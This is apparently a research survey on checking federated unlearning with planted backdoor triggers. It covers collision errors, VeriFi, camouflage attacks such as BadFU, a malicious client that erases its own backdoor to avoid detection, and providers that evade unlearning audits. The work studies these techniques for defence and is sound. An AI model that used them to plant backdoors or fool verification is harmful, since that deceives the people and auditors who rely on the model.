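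Variation in $q$ is a more serious problem for an honest server. The trigger still worked well for a few users whose data was never used to train the model, probably because another user had chosen a similar trigger and the same target label. If such a collision raised one user's $q$ to 50%, that user would wrongly accuse an honest server 99% of the time under the nine-hit rule, and more queries would make this error even more likely. Trying a different random trigger would not reveal the collision. Sommer and colleagues suggest that each user plant several triggers with different target labels and rely on the one with the lowest success rate.

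Copies of the deleted data have the same effect. *Data Duplication* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 model retrained from scratch still had a backdoor success rate of 99.6% on the removed data when duplicates remained in the training set. A server could therefore delete a client's data as requested and still fail the audit if another client held copies of the triggered images.

### What changes in a federation

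Sommer and colleagues trained all these models centrally. On every dataset except ImageNet, they also measured $q$ on users they had left out of training from the start, so those figures describe perfect deletion, not the result of an unlearning method.

In a federation, a client has more control over the audit than a user who uploads data. It runs its own training, so it can use more triggered images or train on them for longer. It can then check whether the backdoor works in the next global model. Because it holds a copy of that model, it can test thousands of triggered images locally without the server's knowledge, which largely avoids the chance variation that comes with only 30 queries. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between trained models, which further queries to the same model cannot reduce.

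The server averages the client's update with others, so in a large federation the global model may never learn the backdoor. A client stops receiving the global model once it leaves, so to run the test it must either stay connected until removal is complete or query the public service, if there is one. If it stays connected, a dishonest server could send it a clean model and deploy a different one, because the server can identify which client receives each model.

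*Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) considers the remaining clients, the server and independent third parties as possible auditors, in addition to the departing client. The remaining clients have their own interest in the result, since a careless removal could damage what the model learned from them.

### VeriFi

*VeriFi* (Gao, Ma et al., 2022) adapted the audit to federated learning. A client that wants to leave notifies the server, then trains its local model on special examples, called markers, and uploads the result. The server applies an unlearning method while the client keeps receiving the global model and measuring its performance on the markers. The client leaves either way, but it trusts the server only if the performance changes by at least an agreed amount. A longer checking period gives the client more evidence, but also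 more copies of a model to which it no longer contributes.

Gao and colleagues compared five kinds of marker, including a backdoor trigger, and seven unlearning methods. They usually used 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, the backdoor success rate was 84.8% after marking and 0.0% once the server had begun to retrain. With robust aggregation rules, the rate after marking was only 6.2% for Krum and 9.8% for median, so the server had almost no backdoor to remove. The model also did not learn the backdoor on four datasets of larger images, including skin photographs and chest X-rays.

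The 0.0% is probably not a true base rate. Gao and colleagues took the second measurement in the round when unlearning started, and a server that retrains from scratch first resets the model to its initial weights. The client should therefore wait until clean accuracy has recovered before it decides whether its influence has been removed.

VeriFi's timing also limits what the markers can test. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the client added its markers at round 110 and unlearning began at round 120. A server that restored its saved model from round 109 would erase the markers but keep everything the client had contributed until then. To test whether its whole contribution was removed, the client would have to add the markers when it joins and maintain them in every round.

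An experiment with a malicious client shows the same weakness. The malicious client saved a copy of the global model and uploaded it after the server had removed the departing client's influence. Performance on the markers rose again, alerting the departing client, only if the copy dated from the marking period. The experiment used a marker hidden in the model's weights instead of a backdoor, but the reasoning applies to any marker that a client adds just before leaving.

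### Triggers that start to work after removal

In an ordinary audit, a low success rate counts in the server's favour, even if the trigger stopped working because the model is damaged or a defence has blocked it. Some designs reverse this, so that the trigger works only after removal. One of them, DuplexGuard, uses a pair of watermarks (*Privacy Preservation through Practical Machine Unlearning*, 2025). According to *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the data owner prepares a "forget" subset and an "emergent" subset. The backdoor associated with the emergent subset is inactive while the model has learned from both, and becomes active once the server removes the forget subset.

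A high success rate is then positive evidence that the server has changed the model, and a network too damaged to recognise the trigger fails the test. But the emergent subset must stay in the training data, so the method suits a hospital that wants to withdraw only some of its records. A client that withdraws completely would need another client to hold the emergent subset, because removal would otherwise erase both subsets.

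Another drawback of the design is that a successful removal switches on a backdoor. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) uses the same mechanism for an attack. Camouflage examples suppress a backdoor until the server removes them on request. In a control experiment without the camouflage, the backdoor already worked before unlearning. IndirectVerify, another method that Xue and colleagues describe, has a more limited effect. The owner alters one training example so that it influences how the model classifies another, and removing the first example changes the prediction for the second.

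### Where the assumptions fail

#### Removal may be partial

The audit assumes that the server either deleted the data, which gives a success rate of $q$, or kept it, which gives $p$. Approximate unlearning can leave the rate anywhere in between. Gao and colleagues tested three methods that subtract the departing client's past updates, or estimates of them. At the end of training, the trigger still worked on about 30% of CIFAR-10 images and 56% to 59% of handwritten digits. The rates were almost the same when the server did nothing after the client left. The methods probably failed because Gao and colleagues multiplied the subtracted updates by 0.01. One of the three was based on FedEraser, which passed every test in the five-client comparison by Nguyen, Vu and colleagues.

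If a model responds to the trigger 30% of the time, a client applying the nine-hit rule from the CIFAR-10 example would accuse the server 57% of the time. With many more queries, the client would almost always accuse the server, but it still could not tell whether the server ignored the request or used a weak method in good faith. An interval for the success rate is more informative than a verdict. For example, nine hits out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate of roughly 15% to 49%.

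Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, measure how far an unlearning algorithm falls short of complete removal. Their auditor repeatedly trains a model on a fixed dataset plus a random half of a set of candidate batches. After the algorithm removes that half, the auditor guesses from the resulting model which batches were in it. If the guesses are right more often than the (ε, δ) definition allows for a given ε, the true ε must be larger. The test therefore gives a lower bound on ε, with δ set to zero.

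The bounds were very small for algorithms that come with a proof, but for several others they often exceeded 50, which would allow the probabilities of some outcomes to differ by a factor of more than 10²¹ between unlearned and retrained models. A small bound does not prove that an algorithm works well, because a better auditor might find a larger one. The method also requires many training runs, so a departing client could not use it to check what the server did to one particular model, though an operator or a regulator could use it to choose an algorithm.

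#### The backdoor may fade by itself

The client measures $p$ before removal and assumes it would stay the same if the server did nothing. If other clients keep training the model, the trigger may fade, and a server that ignored the request would then pass the audit. Sommer and colleagues therefore advise users to measure $p$ and $q$ close to the deletion request and to check the result promptly.

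The law allows the server more time than this. Nguyen and colleagues note that the GDPR normally gives an organisation one month to respond to an erasure request, and up to two more in complex cases. A federation that is still training could complete hundreds of rounds in that time. If the client can obtain the global model during this period, the client should keep measuring the success rate. A sudden drop when the server reports the removal is better evidence of removal than a low rate three months later, because the rate can also decline gradually through ordinary forgetting.

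#### The server may recognise the auditor

Sommer and colleagues assume that the server cannot tell which user is sending a query. Otherwise, it could answer each user who requests deletion from a separate model trained without that user's data. They suggest sending queries through an anonymous communication network, which works for a public service but not for a hospital that receives the global model directly from the server.

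Another option is to hide the removal request, because a server that does not know who asked for removal cannot prepare a special model for that client. *EFU* (2025) points out that existing federated unlearning methods rely on the server's cooperation and reveal to it that a client wants to leave. For methods in which the client does the unlearning itself, *EFU* uses encrypted updates and secure aggregation to conceal the request.

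Even anonymous queries go to a model that the server runs. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) stresses that the audited provider controls the answers and that planted signals must be prepared before training. Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that testing alone cannot show that a server ran the prescribed unlearning algorithm, because a dishonest server may fabricate the results.

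#### The trigger may not represent the rest of the data

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the audit against two kinds of evasion by a dishonest provider. In the first, the provider reused its original training run with small changes, so the final model still depended on the data the provider had promised to delete. The audit caught this almost every time. In the second, the provider retrained without the deleted data but steered the training to imitate that data's influence. The audit cleared this provider about as often as an honest one.

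The second evasion succeeded because the audit works only if the trigger and the rest of the user's influence disappear together. Here the trigger disappeared, while the provider tried to preserve the rest. It preserved little when the deleted data resembled the remaining data. On CIFAR-10, the original model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 100 out of 100 on the deleted examples. The honestly retrained model scored 83.6 and two versions of the evasive model scored 83.8 and 82.4, so by this measure the provider gained almost nothing by cheating.

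The provider gained somewhat more when deletion left the remaining data unbalanced between classes. On handwritten digits, the evasive model scored 92.8 on ordinary test images and the honestly retrained model scored 89.9, though both figures varied widely between runs. The provider had full access to the training data, which a federated server does not have. The experiment therefore disproves the assumption but does not show that a server could evade a federated audit in the same way.

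### The cost of planting real backdoors

To audit a server with a trigger, a client must put a working backdoor into a model that other people use. The backdoor has little effect on ordinary accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Gao and colleagues, backdoor markers lowered clean accuracy by 0.53 percentage points, less than any of the other four kinds of marker. Adding them took 264 seconds, compared with 10 to 100 seconds for most of the others, but the extra time would hardly matter to a client such as a hospital.

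The larger drawback is the security risk. Anyone who learns the trigger can use it against every client that relies on the global model. Effective removal eliminates this danger, but if the server ignores the request or uses a weak method, the backdoor stays in the deployed model. The risk therefore lasts longest in the cases the audit is meant to detect. Gao and colleagues consider backdoor markers unsuitable for federated learning for this reason, although they include them in their comparison.

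Each additional auditor adds another backdoor and makes collisions between triggers more likely. The server also cannot distinguish a client preparing an audit from an attacker, since both send the same kind of update. In a small federation, the clients could agree in advance who may plant triggers and which target labels are allowed. The server must not learn the triggers, however, or it could suppress them without removing the rest of the client's influence.

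Several designs reduce the danger that someone will find the trigger and misuse it. Sommer and colleagues suggest that a server checking its own deletion process could use an extra "outlier" label as the target and never act on it. Someone who found the trigger could then prevent the model from giving a useful answer, but could not make it give a false answer of their choice. *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* (2024) proposes a trigger that works only with a secret key. Without the key, the model correctly classifies images that carry the trigger. The design lets a client prove that it contributed to a model. A removal test could use the same signal if the signal disappears when the client's influence is removed.

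Other methods avoid triggers. *PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, 2026) uses fingerprints that clients can check without interfering with the model. Gao and colleagues recommend markers made from the client's own examples that the model tends to get wrong. The client relabels these examples with the model's usual wrong answer and trains on them until the loss is low. Effective unlearning should make the loss rise again. These markers still worked under Krum and median aggregation. The client does train on false labels, and clean accuracy fell by 2.82 percentage points, about five times as much as with the backdoor, although Gao and colleagues call the method non-invasive.

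An operator could also plant the trigger only in a separate trial run of the federation. This would test whether the unlearning method works without putting a backdoor in the deployed model, but a departing client would still not know whether the server had applied the method to that model.

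## What a low or a high success rate fails to show

When the backdoor success rate drops after a removal, it is natural to conclude that the client's influence has gone. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Before the removal, the trigger worked, and it worked because of the departing client.
2. A low success rate afterwards means that the trigger no longer changes the model's answers.
3. The removal procedure caused the drop.
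4. Whatever erases the response to the trigger also erases the rest of what the client taught the model.

An experimenter can check the first premise by measuring the success rate before the removal and comparing it with the base rate. The premise was false in the sketch federation with one malicious client, where the trigger barely worked even before the removal. The other three premises are harder to check, and each can be false in an experiment that looks sound.

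### A trigger that still works despite a low score

The success rate measures only how often the model gives triggered inputs the target label, so it can be low even when the trigger still changes the model's answers. Gradient ascent, for example, trains the model away from the target label on triggered images. Afterwards, the model might recognise a truck without the trigger but label it as a ship, which is not the target label, when the trigger is added. The success rate would then be as low as if the backdoor had been removed. Something like this may have happened right after gradient ascent in the five-client comparison by Nguyen, Vu and colleagues.

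The remedy is to score triggered images against their true labels as well. If the trigger has no effect, the model's accuracy on them will match its accuracy on the same images without the trigger.

The problem is worse for models that write text, because exact matching misses a backdoored response whose wording differs from the target. A model that still refuses every triggered request can therefore score 0%. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem in their GPT-2 experiment because their model had to choose one of four categories.

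For free text, an experimenter can instead measure how many good answers the trigger spoils:

$$\text{spoiled share} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers with the trigger}}{\text{share of good answers without it}}$$

If a model answers 80% of questions well, but only 40% of the same questions when they contain the trigger, the spoiled share is 50%, whether or not the attacker's sentence appears. This measure relies on a person or another model to judge which answers are good. The spoiled share also stays the same if the removal damages the model equally with and without the trigger, so the experimenter still needs to compare the model's ordinary answers with those of a retrained model.

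### A client that erases its own backdoor

A success rate can also fall to the base rate when nobody has removed the client. Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2023), in *Get Rid Of Your Trail*, designed a method for an attacker that has achieved its aim, or fears detection, and wants to destroy the evidence while staying in the federation. Whenever the server selects the malicious client, it starts from the global model $w_t$ and trains its copy $w$ to minimise

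$$\ell(w;\ \text{ordinary images}) \;-\; \ell(w;\ \text{triggered images, target label}) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert \omega \cdot (w - w_t)\rVert_1$$

The first term keeps the model accurate on the client's ordinary images. The minus sign in front of the second term makes the client train away from the target label when the trigger is present. The third term penalises changes to the global model, so that the server does not detect an unusual update. The penalty $\omega$ is high for weights that matter for ordinary images and low for those that matter mainly for the backdoor, and $\lambda$ sets its overall strength.

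Alam and colleagues tested four combinations of dataset, trigger and attack. One of the 100 clients was malicious, and the server picked ten clients per round. The malicious client started planting its backdoor at round 100, when the global model had stabilised, and continued until the backdoor worked on 90% of triggered images. Five rounds later it began to erase the backdoor. On average, the final success rate was 42% to 49% lower than when the client stopped contributing. The backdoor also faded in those comparison runs, so the total drop was larger than these figures. The client's updates were about the same size as honest ones. The client took part in every round of the erasing phase, which is normal for a hospital but unlikely for a phone.

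By the end, the trigger no longer worked, but the client's ordinary images still influenced the model, and the first term of the formula had even reinforced that influence. An operator who judged removal by the success rate could not distinguish this client from one whose whole contribution had been removed.

Some removal tests come close to the same situation by accident. When the departing client reverses its training, as in the method by Halimi and colleagues, it raises the loss on all its data. In published tests of such methods, between 66% and 90% of that client's images carried the trigger. Raising the loss on the client's data then mostly means raising it on triggered images, which the attacker in *Get Rid Of Your Trail* does on purpose. A good result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work for a real hospital, whose data contain no trigger. The test would be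 more informative if testers put the trigger on fewer of the client's images and measured the model's accuracy on the rest separately, provided that the backdoor still took hold.

### Why a trigger is a poor substitute for ordinary data

The fourth premise, that the trigger and the client's other influence disappear together, is the most doubtful. Ordinary clients teach a model many of the same things. One hospital's X-rays of broken wrists look much like another's, so the model keeps learning to recognise broken wrists after one hospital leaves. Other clients' data does not reinforce the trigger, and honest clients' correctly labelled images indirectly work against it. Further training may therefore erase the trigger but preserve most of the client's other influence.

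In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten clients and a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. They trained two global models. In the first, the client due to leave held ordinary images, and in the second it held backdoored ones. The other nine clients then kept training each model without it. The second model quickly stopped giving the false labels to the departed client's backdoored images. The first model's accuracy on the departed client's ordinary images fell only slightly.

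Further training would thus have passed a backdoor test for removal, although it removed little of an ordinary client's influence. However, the paper plots its results without exact figures and specifies neither the trigger nor the target label. Wei and colleagues also tested the backdoored model on images that the client had used in training. The curve therefore shows how fast the model forgot those particular false labels, which may differ from how fast it stopped responding to the trigger on new images.

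#### Memorised and shared examples

To find out what the model retains about ordinary data, Wei and colleagues separate the images that only the departing client could have taught it from those that it would have recognised anyway. For each of the client's images $x$ with label $y$, they compute a memorisation score:

$$\text{mem}(x, y) = P(\text{original model labels } x \text{ as } y) - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} P(\text{retrained model } j \text{ labels } x \text{ as } y)$$

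The original model was trained with the client, and the $J$ retrained models were trained without it. Wei and colleagues used three retrained models because retraining gives a slightly different result each time. If the original model and all three retrained models always label an image correctly, the score is 0, and the client's copy of that image made no difference. If only the original model labels the image correctly, the score is 1.

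They then rank the client's images by score and divide them into five groups: the top 5%, the next three bands of 5%, and the remaining 80%. They treat the top 20% as memorised and the rest as mainly shared knowledge. This cutoff is a convention based on earlier work, which found that networks tend to memorise unusual examples and learn typical ones as general patterns. After a removal, accuracy on each group should be close to the retrained models' accuracy on that group.

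Accuracy over all the client's images can hide a failure that accuracy on each group would show. An unlearning method might fail to remove the influence of the memorised images and also make the model less accurate on typical ones, and the two errors could cancel out in the average.

#### How the similarity of clients' data changes the result

In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, without backdoors, Wei and colleagues varied how alike the clients' data were by changing a parameter α, which controls how evenly each class is spread over the clients. At α = 10, all the clients hold a similar mix of classes. As α approaches 0, each client holds a single class that no other client has. The table compares models retrained from scratch with a model that the remaining clients trained further. The row for α = 0.5 comes from a related experiment in the same paper.

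| α | Accuracy on all the departed client's images: further training | Retrained | Accuracy on the 5% most memorised: further training | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.1 | 56.41% | 41.30% | 92.79% | 48.39% |
| 0.5 | 96.30% | 80.41% | 86.60% | 15.89% |
| 1 | 97.73% | 74.19% | 100.00% | 15.07% |
| 10 | 99.60% | 77.76% | 100.00% | 7.00% |

At α = 10, further training removed almost none of the departed client's influence. The model still recognised 99.60% of that client's images, compared with 77.76% for a model never trained on them, and it recognised all of the most memorised ones. Clean accuracy was nearly identical (78.69% against 78.59%), so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference.

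These memorised images show why a trigger is a poor substitute even for the unusual part of a client's data. Other clients' data provide little support for the label of an odd but correctly labelled photograph, but they don't contradict it either, so further training after the model has converged has little tendency to change the model's prediction. A trigger is paired with a false label, so training on honest images of the same class works against the learned association.

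The 7% figure probably exaggerates the gap, because images enter the top group when the retrained models get them wrong. If the same three models both defined the groups and supplied the 7%, a fourth retrained model would probably do better on that group. The comparison over all the client's images does not select images this way, and its gap of almost 22 percentage points is far larger than the standard deviation between retrained models, which was 0.63 points.

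At the other extreme, where the clients' data did not overlap, further training matched retraining perfectly, but the models classified only 14% to 16% of test images correctly, when random guessing would give 10%. This only weakly supports Wei and colleagues' conclusion that further training is enough in such cases. The general trend is more convincing, because Romandini and colleagues also found that a departed client's trace faded quickly when the clients' data were very different and lasted when the data were alike.

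#### Why shared knowledge should remain

The retrained model at α = 10 still recognised more than three-quarters of the departed client's images because it had learned from the other clients what cars and birds look like. This is not a failure of removal, since removing a client's influence does not require erasing what the model learned from others.

Wei and colleagues give three reasons for leaving shared knowledge in place. Erasing it makes the model worse at its ordinary task. Erasing it is also unfair to the remaining clients whose data most resemble the departed client's, because the model loses more accuracy on their data than on other clients'. And it would not last, because the remaining clients would soon teach the model the same patterns again.

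They also make the argument in terms of information theory. Let $W$ be the model's weights, $A$ the departing client's data and $B$ everyone else's. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the data reveal about the weights. What a removal has to take away is the difference between a model trained on everything and a model trained on the rest:

$$I(W; A, B) - I(W; B) = I(W; A \mid B)$$

The right-hand side is the information that the client's data add when everyone else's data are already known, so it excludes anything that both supply. One part is the information that only the client's data supply, which Wei and colleagues identify with memorisation. The other part emerges only when the client's data are combined with the others'.

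They argue that the second part is small enough to ignore, using an approximation that works best when the original and retrained models are close together. But when they measured the loss along the straight line from an original model to a retrained one, it rose sharply before falling again. The two models therefore lie in separate regions of low loss, which casts doubt on the argument, and memorised examples may not account for everything a removal should erase. The case for keeping shared knowledge doesn't depend on the approximation, because it follows from using the retrained model as the standard.

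#### Passing one test and failing the other

Wei and colleagues applied their grouped measure to several unlearning methods. Two of these, Halimi and colleagues' reversed training and FedOSD, did well in backdoor tests elsewhere. FedOSD left a success rate of 0.5% in the GPT-2 experiment. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100 for ten clients with similar data.

| Model | All the departed client's images | 5% most memorised | 80% least memorised | Clean accuracy |
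|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 81.4% | 23.2% | 91.1% | 62.3% |
| FedOSD | 81.2% | 54.0% | 85.7% | 58.6% |
| Halimi and colleagues | 78.9% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 52.6% |
| FedMemPrune | 80.8% | 30.8% | 89.5% | 63.3% |

FedOSD's errors cancelled out. Over all the client's images, its result was within 0.2 percentage points of the retrained model's, but it recognised more than twice as many of the most memorised images as the retrained model did, and fewer of the typical ones. The method by Halimi and colleagues had the same fault and also lost almost ten points of clean accuracy. Both methods had done well in backdoor tests, but neither had erased what was specific to the client. The backdoor tests used other datasets and settings, so the comparison is indirect and does not show that a single model can pass the backdoor test and fail the memorisation test.

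Wei and colleagues propose FedMemPrune, which resets the weights that the remaining clients' training would hardly change, on the theory that these hold much of what the model has memorised. The remaining clients then train the model further. FedMemPrune came closest to retraining, although Wei and colleagues also chose the measure.

Neurotoxin, an attack designed to make backdoors last, places a backdoor in much the same kind of weights as those that hold memorised data. Such a backdoor might resemble memorised data more closely than an ordinary one, and might make a stricter removal test. This remains a guess until someone measures the backdoor and the memorised data in the same model.

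### The conflict over continued training

In Wu and colleagues' "Forgetting" control, the honest clients went on training the backdoored model, and the backdoor survived on every task. If honest training always erased backdoors quickly, removal tests would be flawed, because any method that included a few rounds of further training would pass.

| Task and network | Success rate with the malicious client | After further training by the others | Retrained without it |
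|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 98.9% | 77.2% | 0.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG9 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 96.2% | 94.3% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 94.7% | 93.0% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 86.9% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
| German road signs, AlexNet | 96.0% | 86.5% | 0.0% |
| IMDB film reviews, DistilBERT | 100% | 100% | 8.9% |
| Yelp reviews, DistilBERT | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |

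Both studies used CIFAR-10, a ResNet and ten clients, and in both, one client with backdoored data took part in the original training. Several differences between the studies could still explain the conflict.

The amount of further training is the most likely explanation for the disagreement between Wu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues. Wu and colleagues do not state how many rounds their honest clients trained for, or at what learning rate. A short run with small steps would leave almost any backdoor in place. In the comparison by Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 backdoor was still strong after ten rounds without the client but worked only about half the time after another thirty. Stopping after the first ten rounds would have led to the same conclusion as Wu and colleagues, while training for much longer might have led to that of Wei and colleagues.

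The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, may also matter. Wei and colleagues used Adam in their federated experiments. Adam adjusts the step for each weight to the size of that weight's recent gradients, so even weights with small gradients, which would hardly change under plain gradient descent, can change a good deal. A backdoor that depends on such weights would be easier to disturb with Adam.

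The two backdoors may also have differed in how much honest data counteracted them. In their image experiments, Wu and colleagues relabelled images of one class as another, for example trucks as cars. Dai and Li found that honest images of the triggered class do the most to erase a backdoor, so mainly the honest clients' images of trucks would have weakened this one. If the client in the other study put its trigger on images of every class, far more of the honest data would have counteracted the false labels.

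That client's data may also have consisted entirely of backdoored images, since Wei and colleagues simply call its dataset the backdoor dataset. Dai and Li found that backdoors trained with a larger share of poisoned images faded sooner. The share of poisoned images cannot be the whole explanation, because the client in the comparison by Nguyen, Vu and colleagues had the trigger on 90% of its images, and its backdoor faded slowly.

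The choice of test images is a less promising explanation. Wei and colleagues measured the backdoor on the client's training images, which a model normally fits better than new ones. That should have made their backdoor seem to last longer, unless the model had memorised each image's false label without learning the trigger as a general rule.

One experiment could settle much of this. A client would add a trigger to some of its images and leave the rest unchanged. In every round after the client left, the experimenter would record the backdoor success rate on new images, the accuracy on the client's most memorised unchanged images, and the accuracy on its typical ones. Repeating this with several learning rates and triggers would show when the backdoor fades before the accuracy on the memorised images does, and when it lasts longer.

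Until then, the claim that backdoors are easy to forget is too general. A weaker form of the objection to the fourth premise still holds, because it only requires that the effects of the trigger and the ordinary data can fade at different speeds. Even when a stronger procedure removes a durable backdoor, that does not prove it has also removed the memorised images.

### When a correct removal exposes a backdoor

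A high success rate does not prove that the server failed to carry out a removal. In the attack that *BadFU* describes, the success rate is low before a removal and rises because the server carries it out correctly.

The malicious client prepares two sets of images with the same trigger. The backdoor images carry the false target label. The camouflage images keep their true labels, so they teach the model to ignore the trigger. While the client trains on both, the camouflage counteracts the backdoor and the model behaves normally. After training, the client asks the server to remove the influence of the camouflage images only. This looks like an ordinary request from a client that stays in the federation and wants some of its data erased. Once the server complies, the trigger starts to work because nothing counteracts the backdoor images.

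The client puts the trigger on less than 2% of the federation's training images, and every image it asks the server to forget was part of its training data. It does not need to enlarge its updates or break the protocol. The attack is designed for small federations with uneven data.

The attack does not depend on a badly designed unlearning method. *BadFU* covers retraining from scratch as well as three approximate methods. A model retrained on the remaining data still learns from the backdoor images because nobody asked the server to remove them, so a model with a working backdoor is the correct result by the usual definition of unlearning.

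A fixed pass mark, such as a success rate below 10%, would therefore condemn a server that had done what the client asked. The comparison with a retrained model gives the right verdict. Suppose the trigger works on 5% of images before the removal and on 90% in a model retrained without the camouflage. If the server's model also reaches 90%, the remaining share is

$$\frac{90 - 90}{5 - 90} = 0$$

and the server passes. If the server ignores the request and the rate stays at 5%, the remaining share is 1, and the server fails even though its model looks safe. These numbers are invented, but they show that a low rate can be evidence of failure and a high rate evidence of success.

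Removing a whole client would normally remove both sets of images together, but the same effect could still occur if the two sets belonged to different clients. For example, one hospital's scanner might leave a small mark on its images, all correctly labelled, and a malicious client elsewhere might use that mark as its trigger. The hospital's data would suppress the backdoor while the hospital took part, so even a perfect removal of its influence could cause the backdoor to appear. The malicious client would be to blame, but an operator who looked only at the success rate might suspect the removal procedure.

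### What a high rate can still establish

Defenders of the backdoor test can reply that most removal tests involve no camouflage and no second attacker. The experimenter plants the trigger through one client and knows that no other client's data contain it. The trigger works before the removal, and a retrained model hardly responds to it. If the model still responds strongly to the trigger after the removal and classifies ordinary images well, the departed client's training is the only plausible source of that response.

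Wu and colleagues' measurements support this. Across eight combinations of task and network, the retrained models scored between 0% and 8.9%, while the models that the other clients had only trained further scored between 76% and 100%. These ranges are so far apart that ordinary variation between retrained models could not account for a high score.

A high rate is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. Suppose, for illustration, that a test gives a high rate in 70% of the cases where a client's influence remains, and in 1% of the cases where it has gone. Suppose also that, before the test, the two possibilities are equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

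$$P(\text{influence remains} \mid \text{high rate}) = \frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.01} \approx 99\%$$

$$P(\text{influence gone} \mid \text{low rate}) = \frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.30} \approx 77\%$$

The difference comes from the 30% of cases in which the influence remains but the trigger has stopped working. Nobody has measured that share. If the effect of a trigger usually fades before that of ordinary data, as Wei and colleagues suggest, the share could be much higher, and a low rate would be weaker evidence that the influence is gone. A high rate would still be strong evidence that the influence remained, with a 95% chance of this even if the test detected only 20% of failed removals.

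This makes the test useful for rejecting methods. Several failed it in the comparison by Nguyen, Vu and colleagues. One was gradient ascent after a short training run, where the backdoor returned almost completely during the repair. A method that cannot remove a trigger from a simple image classifier probably should not be trusted with hospital records.

The fourth premise also matters less when the departing client is malicious. The operator then mainly wants to remove the backdoor, and may not mind if the model still recognises the attacker's ordinary photographs. A success rate that falls to the retrained model's level and stays there is direct evidence that this trigger no longer produces the target label. But an attacker can plant several backdoors at once, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did with ten trigger phrases, and the operator can test only the triggers it knows about.

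## What other evidence of removal adds

A departing hospital's real records carry no trigger, so a low backdoor success rate is only indirect evidence that the model has lost what it learned from them. Other tests measure the model's response to those records, or compare its weights and internal activity before and after removal. Cryptographic checks cover what the server did rather than how the model behaves.

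### Membership inference on the client's real data

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. It is possible because a network usually fits its training examples better than new ones. The simplest attack is to guess that an example was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. A more elaborate attack uses a shadow model, a stand-in whose training data the attacker knows. The attacker learns how the shadow model's outputs differ between its training examples and other examples, then looks for the same difference in the real model's outputs.

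Halimi and colleagues ran both attacks in federations of five clients, using the original global model as the shadow model. They reported the share of the departing client's images that each attack classified as training data. On all three datasets, this share was much lower after removal than before, and close to the share for a retrained model.

A fixed pass mark would be a poor substitute for the retrained model here. In their verification framework, VERIFUL, Nguyen and colleagues give a drop of more than 90% in performance on the client's data as an example of an acceptable result. But when Wei and colleagues compared unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 with clients whose data were similar, a model retrained from scratch still classified 90.31% of the departed client's images correctly, so even full retraining would fail such a test.

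A client that cannot retrain the model has another comparison available. Before training starts, it can set aside a random part of its own records and never train on them. After the removal it runs the same attack on both groups and computes

$$\text{advantage} = \text{share of used records judged to be training data} - \text{share of unused records judged to be training data}$$

Because the client split the records at random, a model trained on neither group should perform about equally well on both, and the advantage should be close to 0. A clearly positive value means that the used records can still be identified from the model's output. A clearly negative value is also a warning, because reversed training deliberately raises the loss on the client's records, and if that loss rises above the loss on the unused records, the used ones can still be told apart.

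Membership inference often gives only a weak signal of removal. *SMS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it before and after an exact removal, in which the server retrained only the part of the model that had used the erased images. The share of these images that the attack judged to be training data fell from 77.4% to 68.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 58.4% to 53.9% on a collection of celebrity photographs. To detect the smaller difference, a client would need roughly 1,000 records in each group, which a hospital can supply but a phone may not.

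The result of Halimi and colleagues is also weaker evidence about ordinary data because 66% of the departing client's images carried the trigger. A retrained model has a high loss on an image with a false label, so a loss-based attack will classify that image as unseen. Suppose an attack recognised all the client's images before removal, and afterwards recognised every ordinary image but none of the triggered ones. Its score would fall from 100% to 34%, although the model had forgotten no ordinary image. The close match with the retrained model makes such a complete failure to forget ordinary images unlikely, but a separate score for those images would have shown whether it occurred. The measurements were also taken after a single repair round, too early to show whether recognition returned later.

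### Markers with correct labels

A marker can make a client's data stand out without teaching the model anything false. Halimi and colleagues flipped 66% or 80% of the departing client's images horizontally and kept the true labels. The model then learns to recognize mirrored digits. A successful removal should lower its accuracy on mirrored test images to that of a retrained model, as it did on MNIST and EMNIST.

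Mirrored images did not work as a marker on CIFAR-10, because a model retrained without the departing client's mirrored images still classified 71.14% of mirrored test images correctly, about as many as ordinary ones. A mirrored truck still looks like a truck, but a mirrored 3 doesn't look like any digit in the training data. Since removal could not produce a visible drop in accuracy, Halimi and colleagues left CIFAR-10 out of this test.

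A marker is therefore informative only if a model trained without the client does badly on it. An experimenter can easily check this by testing marked images on the global model before the client starts to use them. A suitable marker is safer than a backdoor because someone who discovers it can't use it to make the model give a chosen false answer. But mirrored digits are a separate pattern from the client's ordinary digits, so the model may forget one without forgetting the other.

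### Distance between weights

Comparing the unlearned model's weights with those of a retrained model requires no trigger or data. The usual measure is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding weights. One might expect a successful removal to make this distance small.

Wei and colleagues found that a model's distance from a retrained model does not show whether a client's influence has been removed. Two models retrained without the departing client were about 141.9 apart, while a retrained model was about 141.8 from the original model, which had learned from the client's data. A server that removed nothing would therefore do as well on this measure as one that retrained without the client.

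Randomness in training makes each run end with different weights. Different weights can also produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves every output the same.

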